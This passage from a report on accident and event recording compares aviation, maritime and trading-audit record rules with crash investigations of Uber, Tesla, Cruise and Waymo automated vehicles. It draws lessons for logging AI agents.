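Manufacturers can use two voluntary standards to build a recorder without waiting for regulators. SAE J3197, from the engineering association SAE International, specifies a data logger for automated driving systems. It defines a minimum set of data elements, the triggers for saving them and a common record format, and is meant to supplement the EDR. IEEE 1616.1 specifies data storage systems for vehicles at SAE Levels 3 to 5, which range from cars that drive themselves but need a person ready to take over to fully driverless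 cars. NHTSA could cite either standard in its new guidance, which would give companies a common format much sooner than a federal rule would, though using it would still be voluntary.

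## Record-keeping rules in aviation, shipping and algorithmic trading

Airliners had to carry recorders decades before cars did. The rules for aircraft, ships and trading firms specify details that Article 12 of the AI Act leaves to the provider, such as which values to record, how accurate the clock must be and how long the data must last.

### What aircraft recorders store and survive

A large airliner carries a flight data recorder and a cockpit voice recorder, sometimes combined in one unit. The flight data recorder collects measurements from sensors around the aircraft and stores them on a medium designed to survive an accident, as SKYbrary's *Flight Data Recorder (FDR)* explains. The voice recorder stores the crew's speech, radio calls and other cockpit sounds. The international rules for both are in Annex 6 to the Chicago Convention, *Operation of Aircraft* (2022), published by the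 International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for aviation.

Annex 6 requires the newest types of large aeroplane to record at least 82 parameters and keep the last 25 hours of data. The parameters include time, altitude, airspeed, heading, engine thrust, and whether the autopilot was on and in which mode. The US rule in eCFR's *Flight data recorders* specifies the range, accuracy and recording interval for each measurement. Annex 6 also sets minimum recording rates, such as eight times per second for vertical acceleration.

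In many modern aircraft, a computer passes the pilot's commands to the control surfaces, so the surfaces can move while the pilot's controls stay still. The flight recorder on such an aircraft must store both the pilot's input and the position of the surface, so that an investigator can tell whether the pilot or the computer pushed the nose down. A car's event data recorder stores a single steering-wheel angle, which doesn't show whether the driver or the car's computer was steering.

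A flight recorder's memory has to pass the tests in an industry standard, ED-112. The tests include an impact of 3,400 times the force of gravity, an hour in flames at 1,100°C and 30 days at the pressure 6,000 metres under the sea. A beacon helps searchers find the recorder under water. For the newest large aircraft designs, ICAO's Annex 6 also requires a way to recover the data promptly, such as a recorder that ejects and floats or a system that transmits the data before the crash.

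### From two hours of cockpit sound to 25

Voice recorders keep much less. For years they were required to keep only two hours of sound, and they record over old sound as long as they have power. A crash usually cuts the power, which preserves the recording, but if the aircraft lands normally after an incident, the recorder can overwrite the sound investigators need.

In 2017 an Air Canada jet nearly landed on a San Francisco taxiway where four airliners were waiting. The airline flew the aircraft again before investigators secured the cockpit voice recorder, which kept only two hours of audio, and the sound from the approach was lost. *A Boost for CVRs* (Werfelman, 2018) reports that the NTSB counted nearly three dozen events in which a two-hour recording was not long enough. Cockpit audio was lost again in January 2024, when a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines jet and nobody stopped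 the recorder in time.

ICAO set a 25-hour recording duration for cockpit voice recorders on new large aeroplanes. The UK CAA's *NCC.IDE.A.160 Cockpit voice recorder* applies this to aeroplanes over 27,000 kg that received their first individual certificate from 2022 onwards, and keeps two hours for the rest. The US Congress followed in 2024, requiring 25 hours on newly built airliners (Federal Register, 2026), and the FAA issued its final rule on 2 February 2026. According to the FAA, the rule covers airliners built since 16 May 2025 and, from February 2027, other newly built aircraft that must carry a voice recorder. Airlines have until 2030 to refit older aircraft.

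A longer recording loop gives people more time to act before data is overwritten, but someone still has to stop the recording. Annex 6 therefore requires the operator to switch the recorders off after a flight with an accident or incident, and to keep them off until investigators decide what to do with them. This comes close to a duty to preserve records, which the AI Act lacks.

### Protecting the recordings

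Pilots worry that 25 hours of sound will include a lot of private conversation. Annex 13, ICAO's *Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2024), limits how others can use the recording. Any proceedings about blame or liability must be separate from the safety investigation, according to ICAO's *Manual of Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2015).

Standard 5.12 of the Annex bars countries from releasing specific records for purposes other than the investigation unless a competent authority decides that disclosure matters more than the likely damage to the current and future investigations. A court can therefore obtain a cockpit recording if national law makes the court the competent authority.

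The records that Annex 13 protects include cockpit sound and images, witness statements, medical information, air traffic control recordings and the investigators' analysis, but not raw flight data. This fits the rule's purpose, which is to let people speak freely. An AI agent's transcript contains both tool calls, which resemble flight data, and conversations with users, which resemble cockpit sound. A rule modelled on Annex 13 would have to separate them.

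Annex 13 also sets deadlines for investigators, who produce a preliminary report within 30 days and a final report within 12 months, or else an interim statement on each anniversary (IFALPA, *ICAO Annex 13 at a Glance*, 2026). The manufacturer's home country can take part, which gives investigators access to engineers who know how to read the data. Proposals for an AI investigation board often start from this model.

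### Voyage data recorders

SOLAS, the main treaty on safety at sea, requires a voyage data recorder on passenger ships on international voyages and on cargo ships of 3,000 gross tonnage and above. The recorder stores date and time, position, speed, heading, radar images, bridge conversation, radio calls and alarms. It also stores rudder and engine orders and the responses to them, so an investigator can tell a late order from a steering failure.

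Ship recorders fitted since July 2014 keep three copies of their data. A protected capsule fixed to the ship and another that floats free if the ship sinks each hold at least 48 hours, and a third memory inside the ship holds at least 30 days. This solves, at low cost, the problem that aviation had with its voice recorders. The expensive, crash-proof memory can be small because an ordinary disk holds the longer record for incidents that the ship survives.

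### The 2026 code for autonomous ships

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, adopted a safety code for autonomous and remotely operated cargo ships in May 2026. It took effect on 1 July as a voluntary code (U.S. Coast Guard, *Adoption of the International Code*, 2026). The IMO expects to adopt a mandatory version by July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032 (Cyprus Mail, *IMO sets course for autonomous ships with first global safety code*, 2026). Before that, governments will collect data on how well the voluntary code works. The IMO's road map allows the 2032 date to change if the mandatory code isn't ready.

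Under the data-logging section in IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th Session* (2026), systems should store data for at least 30 days, in enough detail to restore a complete record of the ship's operations, including remote operation and automated decision-making where applicable. The operator should give the data to the flag state and marine investigation authorities on request, whereas the AI Act does not give safety investigators such access.

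The code applies the voyage data recorder rules to all the ships it covers, whereas SOLAS exempts cargo ships under 3,000 gross tonnage. It therefore seems that an autonomous cargo ship below that size should carry a recorder, even though a crewed ship of the same size need not. That makes sense, because investigators could interview the bridge crew of the crewed ship.

When a ship is controlled remotely, evidence can also be lost ashore. Under the IMO code, each remote operations centre should keep the data it uses, sends and receives in "reliable and tamper-proof storage". If an operator ashore sent an order that the ship never received, comparing the two records would show it. The code also helps answer question 4, who was in control. Only one master may be responsible for a ship at any time, two places cannot control it at once, and both the ship and the centre should display which place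 has control. An approval document lists which tasks are assigned to people and which to software.

The code is much less exact about recording automated decisions than the older rules are about recording rudder data. It does not list the data fields to record for these decisions, so two shipbuilders could reasonably disagree about what a "complete record" of a collision-avoidance decision contains. One might store every object the software detected and every course it considered, while the other might store only the chosen course.

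Thirty days can also be too short. Suppose an engineer reduces the distance the ship keeps from other vessels on the first day of a 40-day voyage, and the ship hits a fishing boat on day 38. If the system keeps only the minimum 30 days of records, the log no longer contains the change. The operator could avoid this by storing settings changes separately and keeping them longer, since they take up almost no space.

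### Who or what placed the order

A trading algorithm can send thousands of orders in a second and cancel most of them. EU rules require trading venues and high-frequency trading firms to keep records of orders, including cancelled ones, for five years, whereas the AI Act's minimum for logs is six months.

Each order that a trading firm sends to a venue carries two codes, one for whoever made the investment decision and one for whoever carried it out. Either code can identify a person or an algorithm. If a fund manager decides to buy 100,000 shares and uses an algorithm to split the purchase into small orders, the first code identifies the manager and the second identifies the algorithm. If another algorithm chose the shares, both codes identify algorithms. An authority can therefore sort millions of orders by the algorithm responsible without asking the firm to explain each one.

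The code must be unique to a set of program code or a trading strategy. Firms must also record each material change to their trading software, including when it was made, what it was, who made it and who approved it. Together, these records can be used to answer question 3 fairly well. Question 6 is harder to answer because no field contains the reason for an order, so the authority has to request a description of the strategy and work out whether the order fits it.

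### Why clock accuracy matters

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2025) tightened the EU's rules on timestamps. A high-frequency trader's clock may differ from Coordinated Universal Time by no more than 100 microseconds (millionths of a second), and its timestamps must be in steps of 0.1 microseconds or finer. For trades agreed by voice, both limits are one second. The clock rules most likely began to apply on 2 March 2026, the date that Agence Europe's *Authorisation, organisational and transparency standards applicable to consolidated tape providers* (2025) gives for the provisions with a delayed start.

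Suppose a regulator suspects that Firm B saw an order from Firm A and rushed to trade ahead of it. The firms' own records show the orders 50 microseconds apart, and both clocks meet the EU limit.

| Microseconds after 10:00:00 | Firm A's order | Firm B's order |
|---|---|---|
| Time in the firm's record | 300 | 350 |
| Earliest possible true time | 200 | 250 |
| Latest possible true time | 400 | 450 |

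If each firm's clock can be wrong by up to 100 microseconds, the regulator can be certain which of two orders came first only if their recorded times are more than 200 microseconds apart, because the clocks may be wrong in opposite directions. For example, firm A's order might be recorded 50 microseconds before firm B's. If A's clock was 100 microseconds slow and B's was 100 microseconds fast, B's order actually came 150 microseconds before A's. Even if the two clocks could differ by only 100 microseconds, a 50-microsecond gap would be too small to establish the sequence.

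If every permitted error is equally likely and the two clocks are independent, there is about a 72% chance that A was first. That is good enough for a study of thousands of orders but poor evidence for accusing one firm. Finer timestamps help to order events within one firm, where every entry uses the same clock, but not events at different firms, because either clock may still be wrong.

If both orders went to the same exchange, the exchange's clock shows which arrived first, but not which firm acted first, since one firm may have a longer cable. The European Commission also requires firms to identify the exact point in their systems where they apply the timestamp. Otherwise, nobody could compare times from a firm that stamps orders when its program decides with times from a firm that stamps them as they leave the building.

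### Reconstructing the flash crash

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share indices, already down about 4%, fell another 5–6% within minutes and then recovered almost as fast. More than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% above or below those of moments earlier, some at a cent per share. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US share markets, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures markets, published their joint findings on 30 September, almost five months later.

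The futures side was easier to reconstruct because one exchange handled the main contract on the S&P 500 index, and the CFTC could link the trades to accounts. Staff found that a mutual fund company had started a program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed for 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. As high-frequency firms passed contracts back and forth, volume rose, so the program sold faster. In one 14-second period, those firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold.

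Shares traded on many exchanges and private venues, and no single record covered them all. One existing system identified customers but not the time of each trade, while another, which covered only part of the market, had the times of orders but not the customers. SEC staff had to collect files from exchanges and firms and reconcile them before they could analyse what had happened. Assembling this record was much of the work during the five months, though the analysis was also hard.

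The cause remained disputed despite good data. CME, which owns the futures exchange, replied that the fund's orders were less than 9% of volume while the program ran. In 2015 US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a London-based trader, with placing large sell orders that he intended to cancel (a practice called spoofing), including on the day of the crash. He pleaded guilty to fraud and spoofing, but economists still disagree about how much his orders contributed. A record of only completed trades would have omitted cancelled orders like his.

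### The Consolidated Audit Trail

The SEC proposed a single database of orders, the Consolidated Audit Trail, 20 days after the flash crash of May 2010. It adopted the rule in 2012 and approved the detailed plan in 2016. The first contractor was replaced in 2019 after delays, and brokers began reporting share orders in 2020. The database follows each order in US shares and listed options from the customer's broker through every firm that handles it to its execution or cancellation. Each firm passes an order identifier to the next, so the database can link the firms' records. Firms report by the next morning, and under the original plan regulators receive the linked and corrected data within five trading days.

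The database would greatly shorten an investigation of the flash crash, but it has two limitations. It does not include futures, which the fund was selling, so regulators would still have to combine it with the CFTC's data. Also, exchanges must keep their clocks within 100 microseconds of the reference time, but brokers are allowed 50 milliseconds, which is 500 times as much and, in the example of Firms A and B, a thousand times the interval between the orders.

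The main objection to the database is its running cost, which had reached about $250 million a year by 2024, several times the estimate when the SEC approved the plan. Brokers objected to a funding arrangement that let the exchanges pass on their share of the cost, and a federal appeals court set it aside in July 2025. As of late 2025, the database was still operating and the SEC was reviewing its cost and scope.

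Critics object on privacy grounds that the government collects the trading history of millions of people who aren't suspected of wrongdoing. Investors sued on this ground in 2024, and others warned that a single database with so many customers' details would be very attractive to hackers. In February 2025 the SEC stopped requiring brokers to report the names, addresses and birth years of individual US customers. The database keeps a code for each customer, and regulators can ask the broker for the name when needed. This seems a good compromise, because investigators need to see that the same customer placed a set of orders long before they need to know who the customer was.

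### What could carry over to AI agents

Separate decision and execution codes would suit AI agents well. When an agent sends a payment, the record could identify both who decided to pay and which program made the transfer. If firms also passed on an identifier with each delegated task, as brokers do with orders, an investigator could follow the task from one company's agent to another's. Both measures would work regardless of the agent's internal design.

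Synchronised clocks are also easy to adopt, and most agents need far less accuracy than traders. An agent's step often takes seconds, so clocks that agree within a few milliseconds would usually be enough, and ordinary internet time services can provide this. Firms would still have to define which moment each timestamp records. A tool acts on a call some time after the agent sends it, and if the connection is slow, several other events can happen in between.

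An agent's log would need a different form of protected storage, because it rarely has to survive a fire but the agent may have permission to delete files on the computer where it runs. A copy on a separate system, where the agent can add entries but not change existing ones, would serve the same purpose as the ship's floating capsule.

Other features depend on a machine that engineers understand and that changes slowly. A fixed list of parameters stays useful for aeroplanes because altitude and airspeed matter for every aeroplane and keep the same meaning over decades. Agents differ in the tools they use, so a regulator could probably fix no more in advance than a short common core, like the one the JRC suggests, with extra fields for each type of tool.

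Version codes have a similar limit. A manufacturer needs approval to change an airliner's design, and the autonomous-ship code calls for a new survey after major software changes. But an agent's behaviour can change overnight because someone edits its instructions, it saves something new to memory, or the supplier updates the model. An agent's version code would therefore have to identify the program and also point to a stored copy of the instructions, memory and settings in use at the time.

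Overwriting records after 25 hours or 30 days is safe only if people notice the accident quickly. They usually do after a collision, but an agent's payments to a forged account can often go unnoticed for months. The five-year retention period in trading law is a better model for such cases.

Flight data is also useful because engineers can calculate how an aeroplane should respond to a control movement and compare this with what it did. A firm can similarly check a conventional trading algorithm by rerunning the same code on the same market data. An AI model may give different answers to the same input, so a rerun might not reproduce the failure. The record therefore has to contain the model's actual output at each step.

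## What recorded data showed in automated-vehicle crash investigations

US law did not require a DSSAD in any of the vehicles in the cases below, so investigators and injured people depended on data that the companies had recorded for their own purposes, and they had to get it from those companies. How well that worked varied widely between Uber, Tesla, Cruise and Waymo.

### Uber, Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV with Uber's experimental automated driving system hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A test operator in the driver's seat was responsible for watching the road and taking over in an emergency. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash from the driving system's data.

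Uber gave the investigators the driving system's log, video from inside and outside the car, and a record of everything on the operator's tablet. Volvo's factory-fitted modules held another 8 to 15 seconds of data from around the impact. The log contained the following sequence.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | System's label for the pedestrian | Predicted path, or response |
|---|---|---|---|
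| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None; not in the SUV's way |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between stationary and the next lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
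| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the SUV's lane; system plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's path; system holds back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Alarm sounds; system plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | – | Operator takes the wheel |

The log shows that radar detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact, which rules out a failure to detect her. But it doesn't show why the system tracked her for so long without predicting that she would cross. To explain that, the investigators needed to know how Uber had designed the software. Each time the software reclassified an object, it stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path. It treated an unknown object as stationary and predicted that a vehicle or bicycle would follow its lane. The design also didn't account for pedestrians crossing away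 from a crosswalk.

#### The one-second delay

The delay before braking, which Uber called "action suppression", was also part of the design. If avoiding a collision required braking harder or more abruptly than set limits, the system waited one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, or until the operator took over. Uber said it had added the delay because false alarms could cause unnecessary extreme manoeuvres. The system did not alert the operator when the delay began. If it still could not avoid the collision within its limits after the delay, it sounded an alarm and slowed gradually rather than braking hard to reduce the impact.

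An investigator with only the log might have attributed the delay to a frozen computer or a brake failure. The design information shows that the software worked as Uber had designed it, so the inquiry turns to the people who approved the design.

A rough calculation suggests that the braking limits mattered more than the logged delay. Police determined that the SUV could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that road. At that rate it needed about 21 metres to stop from 43 mph, and it was about 22 metres from the point of impact when the delay began, based on the recorded speeds. Immediate full braking would therefore have stopped the SUV or slowed it greatly. If Uber had removed only the delay, the SUV would still have hit the pedestrian at roughly 30 to 35 mph instead of 39.

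#### Recordings that mislead on their own

In the last four seconds before the alarm, the SUV slowed by more than four miles per hour for a right turn at the next junction, as its stored motion plan shows. Without the plan, the speed entries could also mislead, because the slowing looks like a reaction to the pedestrian. An ordinary crash recorder would have kept the speeds but not the plan.

Investigators who went to the site at the same time of night found visibility much better than in the video from the forward cameras. The pedestrian appears in the video only about two seconds before the impact, which suggests that no driver could have avoided her. But in a police test at the site, an officer driving the same SUV could see a person in similar clothing when the SUV was still 637 feet from the impact site. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid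 the crash or make it less severe.

#### What the records and the interviews each added

The operator told investigators that her personal phone was in her purse and that she had been attending to the tablet just before the crash. The tablet's log showed no interaction in that period. Records that police obtained from streaming companies showed that her account was playing a television show throughout the trip. Video from the inward-facing camera showed her looking down from about six seconds before the impact until about one second before. The phone was outside the camera's view, so the case that she was watching it depends on combining these sources.

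Investigators used interviews and company documents to learn what vehicles don't record. Operators said they routinely met pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks, so Uber could have anticipated the situation. Staffing records showed that Uber had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one about five months before the crash. The company rarely checked the videos of its operators, although it had caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy in under a year. The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight among the contributing factors. From the log alone, investigators would probably have blamed the software and missed most of this.

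The investigators also checked Uber's data against the records in Volvo's modules. Most of Volvo's entries duplicated Uber's, and the speeds and movements were consistent. Volvo's modules did not record how Uber's system had labelled the pedestrian, so that part of the timeline depended on Uber. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber supplied a data summary and, at the investigators' request, a playback of the sensor data. Nothing suggests that Uber altered the labels, which reflected poorly on its system, but the comparison with Volvo's records could not have detected such a change.

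### Tesla, Key Largo, 2019

On 25 April 2019, George McGee drove a Tesla Model S through a junction in Key Largo, Florida, at about 62 mph. Autopilot, a system that steers and controls speed while the driver supervises, was on. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Angulo and Benavides Leon's family sued Tesla, and the two sides first had to settle whether recorded data from the crash existed.

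Their lawyers wanted what Tesla called a "collision snapshot", data showing what the car's cameras had detected before the crash. According to The Spokesman-Review, the cameras had detected the young woman. Tesla repeatedly denied having the data, so the lawyers hired a forensic expert, who recovered it. Gadget Review's *Tesla's $243M Truth Bomb* says the expert found the file on the car's Autopilot computer within minutes, and that the car had sent it to Tesla's servers immediately after the crash. If so, Tesla had received the file years before it was shown the recovered copy.

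The plaintiffs accused Tesla of hiding or losing the evidence. Tesla said it had made an honest mistake and had not thought the data was there, according to Value The Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million in Autopilot crash*. That is possible, since a company can search the wrong system or misunderstand its own file names. Either way, the record was unavailable to the investigation until an outsider took it from the car. A list of every file the car had created and uploaded would have shown much sooner whether the data existed, as long as Tesla had to hand over the list.

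#### The verdict and the appeal

Tesla argued that the crash was entirely McGee's fault. He admitted that he was distracted, and TechYes' *Tesla wrongful death verdict court toss* quotes Tesla's lawyers as noting that he had pressed the accelerator, overriding Autopilot, in the seconds before the crash. Recorded evidence that the car had detected the obstacle supported the claim that it should have done more, while the accelerator data supported Tesla's claim that McGee controlled the speed. The data could not establish how far Tesla's design and marketing had encouraged him to look away.

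In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found both McGee and Tesla responsible. Tesla's share was $42.5 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, according to Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla's Liability in Crash Case* (2025). Total compensation was about $129 million, so the jury assigned Tesla roughly a third of the responsibility. The award was for the crash, so it does not settle whether Tesla hid the file or failed to find it.

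The trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, saying the evidence "more than supports" it, as Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. In July 2026 business groups filed briefs supporting Tesla. They included the Washington Legal Foundation, whose *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that the punitive award has no legal basis because the jury held the driver primarily responsible. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending.

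### Cruise, San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors (GM). The Cruise car also hit her, stopped, then pulled forward about 20 feet with her underneath it. Cruise knew it had a recording of the crash.

The recorded data explained the second movement well. The engineering firm Exponent analysed the data, and Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* summarises the results. The woman's feet and lower legs were visible to a side camera from the impact until the car's final stop. The system briefly detected her legs but did not classify or track her. It also did not recognise that the car was already in the lane next to the kerb. According to Cruise, the system misclassified the collision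 as a side impact. The car was supposed to pull over after a side impact, so it drove on at up to 7.7 mph.

#### What regulators learned

By the next morning, Cruise's leaders and more than 100 employees knew about the dragging, according to Luu's detailed notes on the subsequent inquiry. They planned to disclose it by playing the full video to regulators. Electrek's *Here's what happened at Cruise after the pedestrian dragging incident* (2024) reports that the full video lasted 45 seconds and that only part of it got through because of "internet connectivity issues". Staff relied on the video and did not make sure to describe the dragging in words. Cruise's first written reports to NHTSA also left it out.

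Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to find out what had gone wrong. The firm reviewed 200,000 documents and interviewed 88 employees, according to SFist's *Cruise Offers Mea Culpa In Form of Third Party Report* (2024). In its January 2024 report, the firm found that Cruise's staff had not intentionally deceived regulators. It blamed poor leadership, uncoordinated processes, mistakes in judgement and an "us versus them" mentality, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024).

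The inquiry gave the public a detailed account of Cruise's internal messages, which is unusual, but it had limits. Luu notes that the firm did not interview regulators, so it heard only one side of the disputed meetings. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2024) points out that GM was also a client of the firm, and that the report does not cover GM's internal discussions.

California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash. The state's utilities commission fined the company $112,500 in June 2024, and NHTSA imposed a $1.5 million penalty that September for the incomplete reports. In November 2024 Cruise agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine and admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation. That admission is hard to reconcile with the law firm's finding that nobody meant to mislead. GM stopped funding the robotaxi business in December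 2024.

The fines were small for a company of GM's size, and losing the permits probably cost far more. A better log would not have prevented any of this. Regulators needed the file itself, rather than a viewing over a video call, and a written account of what the car did after the impact.

### Waymo, 2025 and 2026

In October 2025, NHTSA began investigating how Waymo's robotaxis respond to stopped school buses. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) requires video of any crash to continue until the event is over, including anything the vehicle does after the collision. For a traffic violation without a crash, the video must run from 30 seconds before the violation to 30 seconds after it.

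The request also covers most of the seven questions. Waymo had to supply:

- the software version at the time of each incident;
- the time at which the car asked for remote assistance, and video of any assistance it received;
- a rendering that shows the video next to the car's planned path and its predictions for other road users;
- a brief explanation of the decisions that led to each collision or potential violation.

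The agency relied on its legal powers rather than asking for proof that the records were unaltered. Under those powers, a company that fails to answer fully can be fined up to $27,874 per violation per day.

#### School buses and a change in the software

In December 2025 Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles. Its account of the cause, in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), depends heavily on version records. The cars already had a feature that moved them out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the system predicted what other road users would do. After that, the system sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on while the bus's stop arm was still out.

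Waymo found the first known case through its own monitoring on 22 September. Its engineers identified the cause in October, and the company updated every affected car between 5 and 17 November. A crash recorder would have saved no data, because there was no crash. The episode shows why it is useful to record ordinary driving and to know which software version a car was running.

Austin's school buses carry cameras that film vehicles passing an extended stop arm. Austin ISD counted 19 violations by Waymo vehicles since the start of the school year in its letter to the company, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025). Five came after Waymo had reassured the district in a letter of 5 November. The recordings let the district check Waymo's claims without asking the company for data.

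#### The remote assistant who answered "No"

The NTSB opened its own investigation in January 2026. Its preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes an incident in Austin on 12 January. An empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up children. The car then sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to a remote assistant in Michigan, who answered "No", and the car drove past the bus.

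This would look like another case of the behaviour Waymo said it had fixed if the bus's video were the only evidence. The remote-assistance record suggests instead that a person gave the car a wrong answer and the car acted on it. The two problems need different fixes, because a better prediction model does little to prevent an assistant's mistake. However, Waymo could also have programmed the car to stay stopped whenever it detected an extended stop arm.

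The published account does not give the reason the assistant answered "No". The video might have been blurred or delayed, the flashing lights might have been off in the frame the assistant saw, or the assistant might have been in a hurry. To find out, investigators need a copy of what was on the assistant's screen, the time the answer took, and an interview. The EU's rules for driverless vehicles do not require this kind of detail, only a flag for a remote operator's input.

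Waymo's chief safety officer, quoted in Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026), said that none of the school-bus incidents involved a collision and that Waymo's cars are safer around school buses than human drivers. The NTSB's account gives this argument some support, since five other vehicles also passed the same bus, but a single bus stop is not enough evidence to compare rates. The NTSB has since added an incident of 25 March to the investigation. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, the safety researcher Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

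#### Did the fix work?

In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the recall had solved the problem. Most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after Waymo finished the update, according to *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (Coglianese, 2026). Waymo says it has received no citations since March (Bot Mutiny, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the*, 2026).

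Neither statement shows whether the fix worked. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months before the fix, and there have been perhaps eight months of school since. Even if the fix had halved the monthly rate of incidents, two-thirds of them would have happened after it. An absence of citations is also weaker evidence than an absence of incidents, because someone has to film the car, report it and issue the citation. The most useful figure would be the number of times Waymo's cars met a stopped school bus before and after the update. NHTSA asked for the number of encounters for each vehicle in 2025, and if those encounters were dated, it could calculate the rate of incidents per encounter.

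#### A child in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026 a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old who had run into the road near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the car was travelling at 17 mph in a 25 mph zone and braked before it hit her. Cameras on the car and at the school recorded the crash. The school's recording adds a view from outside the car that does not depend on Waymo.

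Waymo reported the crash to NHTSA the same day. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) lists the agency's questions, including whether the car was cautious enough for a street near a school at drop-off time. The recordings can establish the car's speed, but someone still has to judge whether it was appropriate. Investigators can compare the speed with Waymo's design documents, which describe how the car was designed to drive near schools.

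#### Closed freeway lanes

The freeway cases have so far produced the least public data. In June 2026, Waymo recalled software that could let a car enter a closed freeway construction zone and keep driving at speed. The company restricted freeway driving while it worked on a fix, according to NHTSA. In November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's cars from freeways. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* says three cars had driven into closed zones near Burlingame on separate occasions, and another had tried to pass a highway patrol car that was holding back traffic.

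*Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Waymo paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. The company then filed two more recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for junctions where a person directs traffic. Waymo was still developing a remedy for the closed-lane problem and said nobody had reported a collision or injury from it.

The public accounts describe where the cars went but not what their systems detected. A car might have missed the cones, detected them but misjudged which lane they closed, or followed an outdated map. Waymo's logs probably show which of these happened, and regulators may already have the logs. Until someone publishes the findings, outsiders cannot tell whether the cars in November failed the same way as those that led to the June recall.

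### Comparing the cases on the seven questions

The table summarises what the public record shows. The Waymo column covers the school-bus cases, which are the best documented.

| Question | Uber | Tesla | Cruise | Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Input | Every detection and label | What the cameras detected, once the expert recovered the file | Woman's legs visible on camera, briefly detected | Car's question to the assistant; full sensor data not public |
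| 2. Action and time | To a fraction of a second | Speed known | Distance and speed of the dragging | Order of events; few exact times |
| 3. Version and settings | Exact software version | Little public detail | Little public detail | Release that caused the 2025 problem |
| 4. Control and authority | System, until 0.02 seconds before impact | Autopilot on, driver pressing the accelerator | System | System, acting on an assistant's answer |
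| 5. People and safeguards | Operator on video; phone and company records | Driver admitted distraction | Staff conduct reconstructed from messages and interviews | Assistant's answer known, reason unknown |
| 6. Reason | From design information | Disputed at trial | Wrong collision type and lane position | Company's explanation for 2025; January case open |
| 7. Integrity | Speeds checked against Volvo's data, labels not | Key file missing until the expert found it | Record complete, regulators' view of it incomplete | Bus cameras confirm the car's movements only |

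Question 2 was the easiest to answer in every case. Answering Question 6 always required information from outside the log, usually an explanation from the company that built the system, which gives the company considerable influence over the result. A regulator can reduce that influence by asking for the design documents as they stood on the day of the incident, as well as the company's later explanation.

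On Question 7, the trouble at Tesla and Cruise was that people entitled to an existing record received only part of it or none of it. The technical literature would lead one to expect tampering instead, which hashes and signatures protect against, but no one has shown that Uber, Tesla, Cruise or Waymo changed an entry. Signing a video would not have kept it from stopping early on a bad connection. Independent sources, such as the computer in the wrecked Tesla and the cameras on Austin's buses, did more to solve the problem of missing or incomplete records.

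### What four cases can and cannot show

The Cruise case shows that a regulator can remain uninformed about a crash that the company has on video, and the Uber case that someone without the design documents can misread a detailed log. One case is enough to prove that such a problem can occur, so rule-makers do not need a large sample before closing these gaps, especially where the remedy is inexpensive.

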